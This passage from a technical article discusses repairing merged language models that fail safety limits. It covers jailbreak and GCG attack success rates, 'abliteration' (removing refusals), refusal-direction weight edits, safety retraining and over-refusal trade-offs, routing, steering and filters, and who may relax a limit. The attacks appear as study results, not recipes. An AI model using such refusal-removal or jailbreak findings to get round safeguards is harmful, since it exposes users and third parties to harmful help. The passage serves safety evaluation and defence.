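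For example, none of the four merges of Gemma-3-1B-IT met all three earlier limits (80% of jailbreaks refused, 80% of harmless prompts answered and 50% of harm grading correct). Dropping either of the 80% limits still leaves no merge that passes, but linear averaging and SLERP pass without the limit on harm grading, so that is the binding limit. The source model for harm grading graded 77% of prompts correctly, so a weak source doesn't explain the failure. Either the limits really conflict or the search was too narrow. All four merges used equal coefficients, so trying a few that favour the grading source would help to show which.

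The same exercise gives a different answer for the merges that Choudhary and colleagues made after retraining the refusing source on fewer examples. With only the two 80% limits in place, linear averaging and SLERP pass if the developer drops the jailbreak limit. Nothing passes if the developer drops the other limit instead, because even the refusing source missed the jailbreak limit. A weak source is therefore the likely reason that no merge meets both limits.

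An apparent conflict between skills can also disappear with a finer search. *CoMerge* reports that task arithmetic kept only 87% of a specialist's score on following instructions. Tuning 1,445 separate coefficients raised that to 99.5%, with a safety score slightly above the specialist's. Full preference training, which adjusts billions of weights, averaged almost the same as the tuned merge (0.998 against 0.997).

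Finer searches need more evaluations, and each evaluation takes more compute on a larger model. *αTransfer* (2026) proposes searching for coefficients on a smaller proxy model instead. For safety limits, the proxy's results are only a guide to where to search on the larger model, because refusal rates may drop sharply at different coefficients in models of different sizes.

A weakness inherited from the base model is easy to mistake for a fault in the merge, as with the Qwen merges' weakness to jailbreak templates. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, a GCG attack lengthened from 100 to 500 steps succeeded on 40% of requests against a Qwen merge and 12% against a Llama merge, although both had complied with at most 10% of fixed prompts. If the limit on jailbreak success is 20%, switching to the Llama base is more promising than trying another merge method on Qwen.

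A merge can fail a small test even when its true rate of harmful answers is within the limit. In the earlier release example, Merge K failed the 5% limit even though its measured rate was 3.5%. If that is its true rate, it has about a 35% chance of passing a new test with 400 prompts. With 1,000 new prompts, the chance rises to about 73%, though the retest counts as another attempt.

### Moving the merge back toward the aligned model

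The cheapest remedy is another merge, this time with the safety-trained model the developer started from:

θ_new = (1−λ)·θ_aligned + λ·θ_merged

If the aligned model was also the base of the first merge, this multiplies every merge coefficient by λ. The earlier search has already covered these merges if it let all the coefficients shrink together, but not if it required them to add up to 1.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested the idea on single fine-tuned models. They trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on four harmless tasks (reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use), with three random seeds each. They merged each fine-tuned model with its original chat model, trying λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the value with the best task score on validation data. They used a classifier to judge the answers to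 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 330 from HexPhi.

| Model and task | HexPhi harmful answers: chat model | Fine-tuned | Merged back (linear) | Task score, fine-tuned / merged back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, medical | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.571 / 0.574 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 67.8% / 69.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, code | 0% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 52.6% / 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 65.9% / 67.0% |
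| Qwen2.5 7B, tool use | 9.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 0.937 / 0.949 |

The medical and tool-use scores measure how closely answers resemble reference answers. Merging back lowered the HexPhi rate in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and raised the task score in nine. The other three task scores fell very slightly. For Llama 3, merging also restored most of the instruction-following ability that fine-tuning had damaged.

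Four of the twelve fine-tuned models and seven of the twelve merged models pass a 5% limit on HexPhi. No fine-tuned or merged Qwen model passes, and the Qwen chat model they are built on also fails. Only two of the twelve merged models meet the stricter requirement of being no worse than their chat model.

Choosing λ by task score does not constrain safety. On the Llama medical task, the selected SLERP merge gave harmful answers to 24.3% of HexPhi requests, against 4.1% for the linear merge. The difference probably comes from the λ chosen for each merge, since the two methods are nearly equivalent for models this close. Some categories of harm did not improve, and Farn and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or over-refusal.

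Another repair that needs no training works on the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take this direction, r, from the original chat model and write it into one layer of the fine-tuned model:

W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·Π·W

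W is a weight matrix, α sets the strength, and Π keeps only the output directions that harmful prompts use most. The edit is meant to strengthen refusal on harmful requests and have little effect on others. In a preliminary test without Π, on a medical version of Llama 2 7B, the edit cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%. Using the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction cut the rate only to 25%. The success rate of one other attack rose slightly, from 1.4% to 2.8%. Chhabra and colleagues report a negligible change in false refusals for the full method, but they tested only single fine-tuned models, not merges.

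### Retraining a source

If leave-one-out merges suggest that one source model is causing the failure, the developer can retrain that model with some data from the other domains, as Cohere did with Command A's experts. If the model's task vector is too long, shrinking it is worth trying first because it takes less training. Cohere also made sure that the experts' shared starting model could already read long documents, because that skill was hard to recover once lost.

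Xie and colleagues explain with a small example why specialists trained on one goal each can merge badly. Take a model with two weights, x and y, and two goals to maximise:

r₁ = −(x−1)² − (y−1)² and r₂ = −(x−3)² − 4(y+1)²

The best model for the first goal is (1, 1), and the best for the second is (3, −1). Their average is (2, 0), but the model that maximises the average of the two goals is (2, −0.6), because the second goal is four times as sensitive to y as the first. Training one source on a 60:40 mixture of the goals and the other on a 40:60 mixture gives models at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average is (2, −0.58), which is very close to the optimum.

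An experiment on Llama 2 7B, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared merging sources trained on mixed rewards with merging specialists trained on one reward each. The Pareto front had a hypervolume of 6.87 with the mixed sources and 6.05 with the specialists. Training on mixed rewards takes no more compute than training on single ones. The experiment used importance weights rather than limits, so it shows that mixed sources give a better set of merges, but not that any of them would meet every limit. A developer retraining a coding source could include in its data both refusals and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The retrained source would have a new task vector, so the developer would have to restart the search for merge coefficients.

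### Training the merged model

A short round of safety training after the merge, like the polishing of Command A, is a more direct repair. But training only on refusals will probably make the model meet one limit and violate another.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. Training on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on the target requests from 9% to 85%. The average share of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.14%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

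They then added about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the harmful requests, on the same topics but with a different intent. On new pairs, refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on the harmless half and from 91.9% to 87.7% on the harmful half. If the limits were at least 90% refusals on the harmful half and at most 10% on the harmless half, the model trained without the counterparts would meet only the first limit, and the model trained with them only the second. A developer could try intermediate amounts of this data and test each result, as in a search over merge coefficients.

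Harmless data helps most when it resembles what the model wrongly refuses. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples matched to wording that triggers refusals gave a better balance than about 22,000 general instructions, which left strong over-refusal. The source of the answers also matters. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to harmless prompts with checked answers from Qwen itself, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%.

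If the developer trains the merged model further, they have to repeat every test, including tests of skill and those the merge had already passed. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes two models that had an attack success rate of zero but did not refuse selectively.

Skye and Eam's *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (November 2026) put hard limits on the repair itself. The experiment gave OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore refusals that someone had removed from a version of Gemma 4 12B. The paper calls this "rebliteration", after "abliteration", the usual name for removing refusals. The agent wrote its own training conversations, trained successive candidates from the same starting point, and tested each on 338 development questions. It could use a separate holdout set of 337 questions only after choosing its final candidate.

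A weighted alignment score guided the search, but a candidate was rejected regardless of its score if it gave more harmful help than the starting model, if its refusals of harmless requests rose by more than five points, or if it produced more harmful content on a chosen group of questions. The selected candidate was trained on 1,098 distinct conversations. A judge model graded each holdout answer three times.

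| Holdout result | Official Gemma 4 12B | Refusals removed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Judgments of harmful help | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
| Judgments of harmless requests refused | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |

The repaired model had the highest score but failed because its refusals of harmless requests had risen by 7.2 points, and the limit was five. It would have passed under a weighted score. Selection error may explain the failure, because the agent had tried dozens of candidates on the same development questions. Chance may also explain it, because the 348 judgments cover only 116 harmless questions and the model exceeded the limit by the equivalent of two or three questions.

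### Using more than one model

If no single set of weights passes, a developer can build a system from several parts and apply the limits to the whole system.

Routing sends each request to one of several models. The developer could keep the coding and medical specialists as separate models and send all other requests to the aligned model. This adds the risk that a harmful request reaches a specialist, which may refuse less often than the aligned model. Suppose the aligned model complies with 2% of harmful requests and a specialist with 60%. If the router sends 5% of harmful requests to the specialist, the system complies with 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9% of them. Attackers will look for wording that sends their requests to a specialist, so each specialist needs its own jailbreak test.

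Steering changes the choice of words while the model writes. In the method of Xie and colleagues, called Merge and Guide, a value model predicts how good the finished answer will be after each possible next token. The system picks the token with the highest value of

π(token)·exp(γ·V(token))

where π is the merged model's probability, V is the prediction and γ sets the strength. Say the merged model gives 60% to a token that begins a harmful answer and 40% to one that begins a refusal, with predicted values of 0.2 and 0.8. With γ = 1, the products are 0.73 and 0.89, so the system refuses.

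Each goal needs its own value model, but merging the value models into one saves most of the extra computing. Training one took about 22 GPU hours. An "implicit" version needs no extra training because it compares the probabilities of a tuned model and the model it was tuned from, but it requires running two extra models. Across three pairs of goals, steering raised the hypervolume by about 8% on average over merging alone.

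Merge and Guide follows importance weights and does not enforce hard limits. Its guidance is also limited by the accuracy of its reward models, and those for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed with people on only 73% and 74% of test comparisons. The value model can only choose among the continuations the merged model produces, even if all of them are bad.

Filters are separate classifiers that check the request, the answer or both. They can lower harmful compliance a lot, but their mistakes add to the model's own. If a model refuses 6% of harmless requests and a filter independently blocks 5%, together they reject 1 − 0.94 × 0.95 = 10.7% of harmless requests, which breaks a 10% limit that each would meet alone. A filter also covers only the harms its makers defined. For example, Llama Guard 3's elections category covers false statements about how elections work, but not political manipulation.

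| | Extra memory | Extra delay | New failure points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | One full model per specialist, or a small add-on if the specialists use LoRA | One routing decision per request | Harmful requests that reach a weak specialist |
| Steering, merged value model | One model, or two for the implicit version | One or two extra model runs per token | Errors in the value model; no good continuation to choose |
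| Input and output filters | One or two classifiers | A check before writing, and another before the user sees the answer | Harmless requests blocked; jailbreaks that fool both model and filter |

Routers, value models and filters don't help a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

### Training on mixed data, or not releasing

Training one model on all the data together is the most expensive remedy and requires access to that data. It is worth considering after a thorough coefficient search, if the sources are sound. However, in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it met a "no worse than the start" limit only on Llama. Cohere chose merging partly because its experts' datasets differed greatly in size, which makes a single mixture hard to balance. It had plenty of machine-made code examples but much less human-labelled safety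 data.

The developer can also decline to release the merge. Users then go without the combination of skills, but the loss is often small because the source models still exist, and any that meets its own limits can be used as before.

### Who may relax a limit

A developer who has spent weeks on a merge will be tempted to relax a limit it fails. One view is that failing a safety limit should end the attempt. If developers relax a limit whenever a good enough merge breaks it, the limit works like a soft penalty whose weight nobody has specified. The team also knows which change would let its favourite merge pass, so its judgement about that change is hard to trust.

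The other view is that a strict limit can also harm people. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats exaggerated refusal as a second failure that stronger safety training can cause. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that excessive refusal can keep people from legitimate civic and educational information. They call the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate information a choice rather than an objective fact, and say the policies that draw it should be transparent and accountable.

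Some limits are arbitrary. Skye and Eam set a five-point limit on the rise in refusals of harmless requests, and measured the rise from the model without refusals, which refused none. If they had measured from the official Gemma release, the rise would have been 4.9 points and the repaired model would have passed.

Each view is right about some limits, depending on who bears the harm. Over-refusal mostly harms the product's users, so a customer who understands the numbers can reasonably accept more or less of it. Help with a weapon harms people who never agreed to the risk, and neither the customer nor the developer can accept it for them. Cohere draws a similar line in Command A. Business customers can choose a mode that permits sexual content or a strict one that avoids the subject, but no mode permits content that sexually exploits children.

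A good reason to relax a limit would still hold if the developer had never seen the merge's results. For example, the test may have counted correct answers as harmful, or the product may be only for trained pharmacists. Missing the limit by one point is not a good reason. Somebody outside the merging team should make the decision and record the old limit, the new one and the reason. The developer should then test the merge on new prompts, because the old results influenced the choice of the new limit. For limits on severe harm, such as help with weapons, the developer should correct a faulty test but keep the limit unchanged.
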